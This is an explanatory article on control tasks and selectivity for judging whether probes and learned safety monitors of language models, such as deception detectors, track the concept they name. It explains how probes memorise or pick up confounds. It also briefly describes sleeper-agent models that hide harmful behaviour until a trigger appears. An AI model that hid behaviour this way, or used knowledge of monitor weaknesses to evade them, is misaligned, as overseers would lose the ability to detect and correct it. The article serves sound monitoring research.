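# Control tasks and selectivity: testing whether a learned monitor tracks the concept it names

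## Learned monitors, probes and what their accuracy leaves open

A control task is a check on what a trained classifier's accuracy means. A researcher keeps the classifier's training inputs, replaces the true labels with random ones, and trains a second classifier of the same kind on the relabeled data. If the second classifier also does well, the first one's accuracy is weaker evidence about the inputs than it seemed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for research on whether a network's internal representations contain grammatical categories. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. The same doubt about accuracy now arises in AI safety, where developers train similar classifiers to monitor their models.

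A monitor is a learned classifier that flags a named property, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack, while a model runs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitors are needed mainly because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough to rely on alone. When a monitor flags something, the system may stop the answer, pass the conversation to a slower, more thorough classifier, or alert a person.

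A grader scores outputs against a named criterion. Graders include reward models, whose scores steer another model during training, and language models that act as judges. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a grader to decide whether attackers had extracted anything dangerous from a guarded model. Language models wrote a list of criteria for each forbidden question and then checked how many of them an answer met. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many as an unguarded model's answer did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies a grader to ordinary use. OpenAI regenerated the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations with its new model, labelled the replies automatically, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would count as harassment under its policy. The accuracy of such figures depends on how well the grader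 tracks the criterion.

### Representations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. This list is the token's representation, and engineers also call the numbers activations. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers, so a person learns very little by looking at them directly.

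A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a network's representation while the network itself stays frozen. Suppose a developer wants a monitor for deception and writes 100 scripts. In one, the model plays a car dealer who knows about a faulty brake; in another, it plays an employee whose manager asks whether a report is finished. Half of the scripts direct the model to lie and half to tell the truth. The developer runs each script 20 times with different wording, which gives 2,000 transcripts labelled "deceptive" or "honest". For each transcript, the developer stores one representation *h*, say 4,000 numbers from a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer.

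The simplest probe is linear. In Hewitt and Liang's notation it computes

softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *A* is a table of weights with one row per label and one column per number in *h*, and *b* holds one constant per label. Multiplying each number in *h* by its weight in the "deceptive" row, adding up the products and adding the constant gives a score for "deceptive". The other row gives a score for "honest". The softmax exponentiates both scores and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are probabilities: scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts the weights step by step so that the correct labels receive higher probability. With two labels this is logistic regression, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe as the baseline approach to monitoring activations.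 To get a monitor, the developer picks a threshold and flags every text whose probability of deception exceeds it.

A probe with one hidden layer has an extra step:

softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*))

The table *W*₁ turns *h* into a list of intermediate numbers, *g* replaces every negative one with zero, and *W*₂ turns the result into scores. Hewitt and Liang omit the constants from this formula for brevity. Without *g*, the two tables would be equivalent to one, and the probe would be linear. With *g*, the probe can express rules that no single weighted sum captures, such as "deceptive if either of these two numbers is high, but not if both are". For 4,000 numbers and two labels, a linear probe has about 8,000 weights, while a probe with 1,000 hidden units, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, has about four million.

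Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the representations anyway, and developers have begun to rely on them. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as classifiers made from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe as the first filter in a safeguard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested the system in shadow deployment, alongside real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. OpenAI serves two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it, and OpenAI's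 *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the safeguards of the later Astra model as building on that system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers used internally, which run at every token that the most capable models produce when they train or undergo evaluation with tools. These classifiers escalate possible problems to automated investigators that need more computation. The targets that developers name for their probes are mostly cyber or weapons misuse, so the deception monitor in the example goes beyond these deployments.

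### How researchers score a probe

A large enough probe can fit its training examples whatever the labels are, so success on those examples proves little. The developer therefore splits the data, perhaps using 1,600 of the 2,000 transcripts for training and holding out the other 400, which play no part in setting the probe's weights. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly, so 360 out of 400 is 90%.

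That figure should be compared with the chance level, the accuracy a classifier can reach without using the representation. With equal numbers of lies and honest answers, the chance level is 50%. If 380 of the 400 held-out transcripts were honest, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

The property of interest is usually rare in deployment, which is one reason to report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If a probe gives two deceptive transcripts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.1, the deceptive transcript scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. But at a threshold of 0.5, the same probe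 misses one deceptive transcript and flags one honest one, so its accuracy is 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who runs a monitor still has to choose one.

Neither number measures how a probe performs on data of a different kind from the held-out set. Kramár and colleagues used different prompts in their training, validation and test sets, and also made the test sets differ in character from the training data. They found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. Adding more short prompts to the held-out data would not have revealed this.

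### Three explanations of a high score

Suppose the deception probe reaches 90% accuracy on held-out transcripts. The developer would like to conclude that the representation makes deception easy to read. Perhaps the network tracks the difference between what it asserts and what its evidence supports, to keep a lie consistent. Some weighted sum of the representation's 4,000 numbers may then be high only when the network lies, whatever the topic. A linear probe would only have to find the right weights, and they should keep working in scenarios that nobody has written yet.

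It matters how easily a probe can extract the information because, as Hewitt and Liang point out, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in a text. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019) compares the representation to a camera. One can train a network to classify photographs, but nobody concludes that the camera had learned to classify them. Even when the information is easy to extract, a successful probe does not show that the model uses it in its own computation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. They consider this a serious limit for explaining a model and a much smaller one for a safety filter, which is used for detection.

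Memorisation would produce the same 90%. Memorising here means learning to link a recurring input to its label without learning a rule that applies to other inputs. If the developer splits the transcripts at random, about 16 of each scenario's 20 runs go into the training data and about 4 into the held-out data. All 20 have the same label, because the script fixes whether the model lies. The representation of a conversation about a faulty brake very probably encodes that topic, so the probe can learn something close to a list of the 100 scenarios and their labels, with brakes as deceptive, the unfinished report as honest, and so on. The held-out transcripts do not reveal this, because they cover the same scenarios, but the probe would do no better than chance on a new one.

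Hewitt and Liang addressed the same problem for words. Most words in a held-out text also occur in the training text, so a probe that can identify a word can memorise its usual part of speech. Hewitt's post illustrates this with a toy language that has three parts of speech, *Q*, *R* and *S*, and a representation with only two symbols, which do not separate *R* from *S*. If the representation also identifies each word, the probe can learn from the labels which words are *R* and which are *S*, and so score well even though the representation does not encode the distinction.

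How much a probe can memorise depends on its capacity, the range of labellings that its kind of classifier can learn from given inputs and data. If three scenarios are represented by the numbers 1, 2 and 3, there are eight ways to label them as deceptive or honest. A linear probe can learn only six, because it cuts the number line once and so cannot label the middle scenario differently from both its neighbours. A probe with two hidden units can learn all eight. Capacity also increases with the length of the representation. When each scenario is represented by 4,000 numbers, even a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 100 distinct points, so a simple formula does not guarantee that a probe won't memorise.

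The probe may also have learned a confound, a different property that correlates with the named concept in the training data. If 45 of the 50 deceptive scripts involve selling something and only 5 of the 50 honest ones do, a probe that detects only sales talk would be right 90% of the time. Holding out whole scenarios would expose a probe that works as a lookup list, but not this one, because sales talk would still predict deception in new scripts by the same author with the same habits. The probe would misclassify an honest dealer or a lying doctor. Barez and colleagues give an example from linguistics: a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech, so a probe meant to detect part of speech can detect frequency instead.

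Confounds can be hard to spot. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to detect "sleeper agents", models with a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the prompt. The team averaged the model's representations of short exchanges in which it answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, then subtracted the average for exchanges in which it answers "no". The resulting direction separated triggered prompts from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two groups of prompts lay so far apart that many directions would separate them. The probe worked as a detector for those models, but it is less clear that its direction represents danger if directions unrelated to danger would also have worked well.

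### What a random-label test is for

Hewitt and Liang designed their test to address memorisation. To apply it to the deception monitor, the developer flips a coin for each of the 100 scenarios, gives all 20 runs of a scenario the resulting label, and trains a new probe of the same kind. The brake scenario may now be labelled honest and the unfinished report deceptive. The network cannot have encoded these labels beforehand, because the coin flips had nothing to do with its training, and any general property of the scenarios matches the labels only by chance. The probe can only learn which scenario got which label. By Hewitt and Liang's reasoning, its held-out accuracy indicates how much such a probe can memorise from the representation. If that accuracy is 88%, memorisation could account for nearly all of the original 90%, whereas at 52% memorisation is a much less likely explanation.

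Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as evidence that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, while low selectivity leaves open that the probe exploited spurious features. This is a broader claim than one about memorising. Assigning labels by coin flip breaks their link to sales talk as thoroughly as their link to lying, so a probe for either property could score 90% on the true labels and near chance on the random ones.

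## The case for selectivity: a good probe should fail on random labels

The coin flips for the deception monitor follow a procedure that Hewitt and Liang designed for words. In 2019, researchers disagreed about how to build a probe. Some used only linear probes, because they wanted to find information that a network makes easily accessible. Others preferred probes with hidden layers, because a network might encode a useful property in a form that no weighted sum can detect. Hewitt and Liang proposed an experiment that could help decide between the two kinds of probe.

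An expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole sentence, so high accuracy may come more from the probe and its labels than from the network. One existing safeguard was to train the same probe on an untrained network's representations and look for an improvement over that baseline. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt considers this comparison useful but points out that it does not directly show what the probe can do on its own.

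The control task supplies that information, because only the probe can have learned it. If control accuracy stands for held-out accuracy on the random labels, then

selectivity = accuracy on the true labels − control accuracy

Hewitt and Liang consider a probe good if it is accurate on the true labels and inaccurate on the random ones. An earlier paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. Hewitt and Liang suggest craftspeople as a better comparison, since the quality of the work depends on the worker's skill as well as the materials.

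### The part-of-speech control task

The main example is part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. The tags are finer than the categories taught in school. For example, NN marks a singular common noun, NNS a plural common noun, and VBD a past-tense verb. The control task depends on the difference between word types and tokens. A type is a distinct word in the vocabulary, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text, so "the dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four types.

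To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang number the tags from 1 to 45 and draw one number at random for each word type *v* in the vocabulary. They call this number the type's control behaviour, *C*(*v*). They draw each number in proportion to how often its tag occurs in the corpus, which keeps the mix of labels similar in the two tasks, although they note that the exact distribution isn't crucial. They then relabel both the training and held-out text so that a token *x* has the label *C*(*x*) wherever it occurs, and train a new probe on the same representations with the new labels.

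Hewitt and Liang illustrate the result with two short sentences:

| Sentence 1 | The | cat | ran | quickly | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tag | DT | NN | VBD | RB | . |
| Control label | 10 | 37 | 10 | 15 | 3 |

| Sentence 2 | The | dog | ran | after | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tag | DT | NN | VBD | IN | . |
| Control label | 10 | 15 | 10 | 42 | 42 |

"Ran" has the label 10 in both sentences because it is the same word type. "Cat" and "dog" are both nouns but have different labels, 37 and 15. "The" and "ran" share a label, although one is a determiner and the other is a verb. Knowing the grammar of these sentences does not help predict the second row of labels.

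Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure and randomness. *Structure* means that a token's word type determines its label, and *randomness* means that each type's label is drawn independently at random. Randomness ensures that no network can have encoded the labels in advance. Structure makes the task learnable, since a probe that learns the label of "ran" from the training text can reuse it on the held-out text. If every token had its own random label, even the most powerful probe would do no better than chance on held-out text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that structure gives "love" only one label in the control task, even though the word can be a noun or a verb.

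To succeed on held-out text, the control probe has to identify each token's word type from its representation and then produce the label for that type. It must learn these labels one by one, because the label of "cat" carries no information about the label of "dog". Its accuracy is therefore limited by how many of the held-out tokens have word types that appeared in training. If sentence 1 is the whole training set and sentence 2 is the held-out set, the best possible control probe gets "The" and "ran" right and has to guess the other three tokens. A part-of-speech probe doesn't have this limit, because it can label "dog" as a noun without having seen it in training if the network represents "dog" much like "cat".

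For a whole corpus, the ceiling is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

where *s* is the share of held-out tokens whose word types also occur in the training text, and *c* is the chance accuracy on the remaining tokens. If 95% of held-out tokens have familiar types and guessing succeeds one time in ten, the ceiling is 95.5%. It is high because most words in ordinary text are common ones.

The control task is easy to apply to other corpora. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, applied it to a part-of-speech dataset for Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin, again drawing random tags according to their frequency. They could not use it to check their probes for news topics, because a topic belongs to a whole text while the control labels belong to words. Random labels can also be assigned to repeated units other than words. *Chain-of-Thought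 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a control that assigns one to each position in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Position alone helped to predict the true labels in that study, so the control indicates how well a probe could do just by recovering a representation's position in the chain.

### The control task for dependency edges

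Because tagging is simple, Hewitt and Liang also used a harder task, dependency edge prediction. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to its parent, the word it depends on. In "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday", the parent of "a" is "hearing" and the parent of "hearing" is "hold". The probe predicts the position of the parent for every word except the root, which has no parent. The task is somewhat easier than full parsing because Hewitt and Liang score each prediction separately and the predictions need not form a tree.

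Random positions would not work as control labels. If a word type drew the label 12, it would have no valid answer in a sentence of five words. Hewitt and Liang therefore define three behaviours that make sense at any length:

- attach to self, so that the word's parent is the word itself;
- attach to first, so that the parent is the first token of the sentence;
- attach to last, so that the parent is the last token.

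The control task assigns each word type one of the three attachment rules with equal probability and keeps that assignment throughout the corpus. In the sentence about the committee, "Ways" attaches to itself, "and" to the first token, and "will" to the final full stop. "The" at the start of the sentence and "the" before "bill" follow different rules, so the task evidently treats capitalised words as separate types.

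### How selective the standard probes were

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, a language model published by Matthew Peters and colleagues in 2018. ELMo first computes a vector for each word from its spelling. Two bidirectional recurrent layers then add information from the rest of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang used representations from the lower layer, which they call ELMo1, because other researchers had found it the most useful for a wide range of tasks. They took the text and its annotations from the Penn Treebank, trained on 39,832 sentences, and measured accuracy on the development set.

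For tagging, they compared a linear probe with two multi-layer perceptrons: MLP-1, which has one hidden layer, and MLP-2, which has two. For dependency edges, the probe has to compare words with one another, so a bilinear probe took the place of the linear one. It computes

softmax(*h*₁:ₜᵀ *Ah*ᵢ + *b*)

where *h*ᵢ represents the word whose parent the probe is looking for and *h*₁:ₜ stands for the representations of all *T* words in the sentence. The formula produces one score for each candidate parent, where the linear probe has one for each label. The MLPs instead join the representations of the word and one candidate into a single long vector and compute a score from that.

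With 1,000 units in each hidden layer and no measures to limit complexity, the accuracies in percent were:

| Task | Probe | True labels | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
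| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(Rounding explains why MLP-2's selectivity on tagging is 4.2 rather than 4.1. The paper's running text also gives 16.7 and 1.3 as selectivities on dependency edges without regularisation, but in its results table these figures belong to probes trained with dropout.)

On tagging, replacing the linear probe with MLP-1 improves accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the true labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the MLP's small advantage on the true labels may come from its greater expressivity and not from anything more that it found in ELMo. This is only a possibility, because an MLP that can memorise thousands of arbitrary labels could still have reached 97.3% on the true ones by reading grammatical information in the representation. Its accuracy doesn't show whether it did this or memorised them. The linear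 probe is less open to this doubt, but it still gave the right arbitrary label to seven tokens out of ten.

The dependency results are less clear-cut. MLP-1 predicted the random attachments slightly better than the real ones, which is why its selectivity is negative. But on the real edges, MLP-1 was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, and MLP-2 was 4.9 points more accurate. These gains are harder to dismiss than the 0.1-point difference on tagging. Comparing selectivity between the two tasks also seems risky, because a word type has only three possible behaviours in the dependency control task but 45 possible labels in the tagging one.

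Linear probes have also been more selective than MLPs on newer models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes and MLPs with 64 hidden units on 25 language models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B, across six languages. The probes predicted a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, the dictionary word that "walk" and "walked" share. The control task gave each word form a random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's work. On average, the linear probes were more selective for both properties, although the difference varied a good deal for inflection.

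The same experiments show that selectivity can be low for reasons other than a failure to track the concept. Selectivity was between 40 and 60 percentage points for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, even in early layers where a linear probe identified 80 to 100% of English lexemes. Li and Subramani infer that surface correlations account for most of this accuracy. However, the form of a word nearly always determines its lexeme, so a probe that recognises word forms can do well on both the real task and the control task. Selectivity would then be low even if the model represented lexemes clearly. Li and Subramani also note that the lexeme task has far more classes, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

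A probe with a hidden layer can still be selective. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) used an MLP to tag parts of speech from the representations of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The MLP reached 96% accuracy on the true tags and 63% on the control task. Its selectivity was therefore 33 points, far above the 4.5 of Hewitt and Liang's MLP-1. But selectivity depends on the experimental set-up, and these two set-ups differ in many ways. Starace and colleagues used 17 tags instead of 45 and penalised large weights. They also stopped training the control probe after as many steps as the real probe had needed, whereas Hewitt and Liang by default trained each probe until its results on the development set stopped improving. Memorising arbitrary labels can take longer than learning a regular pattern, so stopping the control probe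 at that point may have lowered its accuracy and raised the selectivity score.

### Making a probe more selective

Machine learning engineers use regularisation to stop a classifier from memorising its training data. They usually judge it by the generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on training data and on held-out data. Hewitt and Liang found that reducing this gap is not enough to make a probe selective. A likely reason is that training and held-out text share vocabulary, so a probe that has memorised a label for each word type does almost equally well on both.

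They tested five ways to limit a probe, changing one setting at a time:

- **Smaller hidden layers or lower rank.** For an MLP, they reduced the number of hidden units. For a linear or bilinear probe, they replaced the weight table *A* with a product of two thinner tables, *LR*. In the linear case, *R* squeezes the representation into a few numbers, and *L* computes the scores from those.
- **Less training data.** They trained on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832, on the idea that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list.
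- **Weight decay.** This adds a penalty for large weights during training.
- **Dropout.** During training, this method randomly sets a share of the numbers in the probe's input, and in an MLP's hidden layers, to zero. It was the most popular method among researchers who trained probes.
- **Early stopping.** They ended training after a fixed number of steps, between 1,500 and 50,000, where the default limit was 100,000.

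The most effective change for tagging was to shrink the hidden layer drastically. With 10 units instead of 1,000, MLP-1 lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on the true tags, but its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, which raised its selectivity to 16.6. (One sentence in the paper gives 45 units for the MLPs, but the caption of the results table gives 10.) Accuracy on the true tags presumably stays high because they group words by a few features that the representation already contains. Arbitrary labels don't follow such features, so the probe has to tell thousands of word types apart with only 10 numbers.

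Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity on tagging, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random labels. But on dependency edges, it considerably reduced accuracy on the real task. Weight decay worked best for dependency edges, but only at the right strength, which Hewitt and Liang saw no way to know in advance. Early stopping had little effect on tagging and helped the MLPs on dependency edges.

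Dropout did not reliably help. At a rate of 0.4 it slightly reduced the selectivity of both MLPs on tagging, because control accuracy rose more than accuracy on the true tags. The table compares dropout with the settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand to get both high accuracy and high selectivity:

| Task | Probe | Dropout 0.4: true labels | Dropout 0.4: selectivity | Hand-picked: true labels | Hand-picked: selectivity |
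|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.1 | 29.8 | 97.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.5 | 4.1 | 97.2 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.4 | 3.4 | 97.2 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 90.4 | 16.7 | 91.0 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 93.8 | 0.7 | 90.5 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 94.7 | 1.3 | 92.8 | 3.0 |

Hewitt and Liang write that the right choice of probe gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout "in all cases", but their own figures contain an exception. The bilinear probe reached a selectivity of 16.7 with dropout and only 7.9 with the weight decay they chose, although weight decay made it 0.6 points more accurate on the true labels. Whether dropout helps seems to depend on the kind of probe, and the evidence against it comes from the MLPs.

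Hewitt and Liang's broader conclusion has more support. Common probes were much larger than they needed to be, since severely shrinking the tagging probes barely reduced their accuracy. Linear and bilinear probes were the most selective even after tuning, and did not need a search for the right settings. But on dependency edges, the tuned MLP-2 was still more accurate than the tuned bilinear probe (92.8% vs. 91.0%). Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, so a researcher may sometimes have good reason to choose an MLP and make it as selective as possible.

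Restricting the probe's input can also raise selectivity with little change in accuracy. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021), a part-of-speech probe first used all 9,984 neurons (individual numbers in the representation) of the language model BERT. Retraining it on the 500 most useful neurons raised selectivity from 14.5 to 31.7 and reduced accuracy from 96.2% to 95.9%. The same cut raised selectivity from 23.5 to 31.8 for a second model, XLNet, and from 22.7 to 34.2 for RoBERTa, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points.

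Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, found much less to gain from tuning. Their probes used BERT's representation of a verb to predict whether the verb allows constructions such as "sprayed the wall with paint". A linear probe had a selectivity of 0.420, against 0.397 for the MLPs, and the best setting of any limit raised selectivity by only about 0.01. But Yi and colleagues represented each verb by a single vector, so no verb in the held-out data appeared in the training data. Memorising training labels therefore could not help the control probe on held-out verbs, and its implied accuracy of about 57% is consistent with guessing between two classes of unequal size. These results are thus weak evidence about how regularisation affects memorisation.

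A practical drawback of selectivity is that it requires searching for settings. Part of the appeal of the rival measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) is that it is meant to work without this tuning.

### Errors of an unselective probe

If an unselective probe reflects a representation less faithfully, its errors might show this. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes for tagging, all with default settings, and compared their errors by hand.

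The MLPs' biggest advantage over the linear probes was in telling adjectives from nouns when the word came before a noun. For instance, they correctly labelled "rental" in "rental equipment" as an adjective, while the linear probes labelled it as a noun. The distinction is subtle because nouns can also modify nouns.

The linear probes were substantially better at recognising singular proper nouns, which have the tag NNP. The MLPs often labelled these NNPS, the tag for plural proper nouns. The errors followed a pattern:

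- "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co."
- "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co."
- "Dataproducts" in "7.8% stake in Dataproducts"

All three words end in *-s*, but each is part of the name of one company, and the treebank labels it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picks up separate signals that the word looks plural and that it is a proper noun, and combines them into "plural proper noun". The linear probe is less able to combine signals this way.

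If Hewitt and Liang are right, the MLP learned from the training labels to combine features of ELMo into a category that ELMo itself does not represent. A researcher who looked only at the MLP's output might then wrongly conclude that ELMo represents plural proper nouns as a category. Hewitt and Liang offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it is a plausible account of a few examples. They inspected only probes with default settings, so we don't know whether an MLP with 10 hidden units makes these errors less often, as their explanation would suggest.

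### Comparing layers

Researchers often use probes to find which layer of a network best represents a property. Several studies had found that part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's lower layer than on its upper layer, ELMo2, which might mean that the lower layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang doubted this interpretation. The lower layer is closer to the input, so a probe may identify individual words more easily there, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

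They trained the same probes on both layers and on a baseline that they call Proj0. This is an untrained recurrent network that receives ELMo's spelling-based word vectors. It mixes information between neighbouring words, but it has learned nothing about how words behave in context. For tagging, the results were:

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP-1: accuracy | MLP-1: selectivity |
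|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained) | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, the lower layer (ELMo1) is 0.6 points more accurate than the upper layer (ELMo2) but 5.4 points less selective. Control accuracy, which is accuracy minus selectivity, is 75.7% for the untrained network, 71.2% for ELMo1 and 65.2% for ELMo2. All three results use the same kind of probe, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Arbitrary labels for words are harder to learn from the upper layer, which fits the idea that word identity is less accessible there.

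Hewitt and Liang conclude that the lower layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity. In a blog post, Hewitt writes that the result is consistent with this explanation but "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better. That seems right, because the experiment shows that probes on the lower layer could have relied more on word identity, without showing that they did.

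The comparison with the untrained network matters more for interpreting ELMo. MLP probes reach 97.1% accuracy on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo2, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo2 had learned nothing about parts of speech. Linear probes, however, are 10.8 points more selective on ELMo2. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on ELMo2 cannot rely on word identity as probes on the untrained network can, and must therefore use properties that ELMo acquired in training. "Cannot" is too strong, because a linear probe on ELMo2 still learns arbitrary labels for almost two thirds of tokens. But less information about word identity was available, and accuracy on the real tags hardly fell, so something else in the representation probably made up for it.

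On dependency edges, the untrained network is clearly worse even on accuracy. A bilinear probe reaches 79.9% on it, compared with 89.7% on ELMo1 and 84.5% on ELMo2. Between ELMo1 and ELMo2, selectivity rises from −1.0 to 1.4 with MLP-1 but falls from 6.7 to 6.2 with the bilinear probe, although Hewitt and Liang describe ELMo2 as more selective across all probes.

Later studies have used selectivity to rank layers. Aduah and Meyer plotted it for every layer of seven language models and found that it was low in early layers, rose through the middle ones and levelled off in the deeper ones, with a slight decline at the end. It was positive in every layer for all their languages except Igbo. They read the curve as showing where the models store grammatical information. But selectivity can rise because the probe gets better at the true tags or because it gets worse at the random ones. With ELMo2,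 only the random labels became harder. Distinguishing these cases requires the raw accuracies, which Aduah and Meyer give in an appendix.

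## The case against selectivity: the most accurate probe is the best measure

When Hewitt and Liang picked probes by hand, they accepted slightly lower accuracy for higher selectivity. Tiago Pimentel and five co-authors reject this tradeoff in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat a probe as a way to measure how much information a representation holds about a label, so they argue that a researcher should always use the probe that predicts the label best, however complex it is.

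### Probing as a measurement of information

Information theory expresses uncertainty about a label *T* as its entropy, in bits:

*H*(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

The sum runs over the possible labels, and *p*(*t*) is the probability of each. If half the transcripts in the deception example are deceptive, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If 95% are honest, it is about 0.29 bits, because "honest" is nearly always the right guess.

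The conditional entropy *H*(*T*|*R*) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation *R*. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

*I*(*T*;*R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T*|*R*)

Suppose half of the representations come from transcripts that have a 90% chance of being deceptive, and the other half from transcripts that have a 10% chance. Knowing the representation then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the transcript is deceptive, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

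In practice nobody knows these true probabilities, but a probe supplies estimates of them, *q*. The probe's cross-entropy, *H_q*(*T*|*R*), is the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the correct label. Training usually minimises this quantity, which has two parts:

*H_q*(*T*|*R*) = *H*(*T*|*R*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over representations. It measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero if they match and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy is therefore never lower than the true conditional entropy, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

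*I*(*T*;*R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H_q*(*T*|*R*)

In the example, a cautious probe that gives probabilities of 70% and 30% where the true ones are 90% and 10% has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits, so the representation holds at least 0.36 bits about deception. A better probe that gives 85% and 15% has a cross-entropy of 0.48 bits, which raises the bound to 0.52. No probe can raise it above 0.53. Both probes are 90% accurate because they always assign the higher probability to the more likely label, so "best" in this argument strictly means having the lowest cross-entropy. The bound applies to the true distribution of examples, so the researcher has to estimate the cross-entropy on held-out data.

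Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe succeeds because the representation encodes linguistic structure or because the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel's team call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict held-out labels from the representation *R* only if *R* holds information about them. Extra capacity cannot push the expected loss below *H*(*T*|*R*).

By the same reasoning, a probe with high control accuracy has correctly measured the information that the representation holds about the random labels. Once Hewitt and Liang have drawn these labels, a token's word type determines its label, and ELMo's representation largely reveals the word type. The representation therefore holds a good deal of information about the labels, even though ELMo's training had nothing to do with them.

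### Why a representation holds as much information as its sentence

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing a variable cannot add information. For any function *f*,

*I*(*T*; *f*(*R*)) ≤ *I*(*T*;*R*)

BERT computes its representations from the sentence *S*, so they cannot hold more information about any label than the sentence does. Pimentel's team argue that they also hold no less. If no two sentences have the same representations, then some function recovers each sentence from its representations. Applying the inequality to that function shows that the sentence cannot hold more information about the label than the representations do, so the two amounts are equal.

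This argument assumes that every contextual representation is unique, meaning that two tokens have the same representation only if they are the same token in the same sentence. The team consider this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence has essentially no chance of occurring. They set aside the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision.

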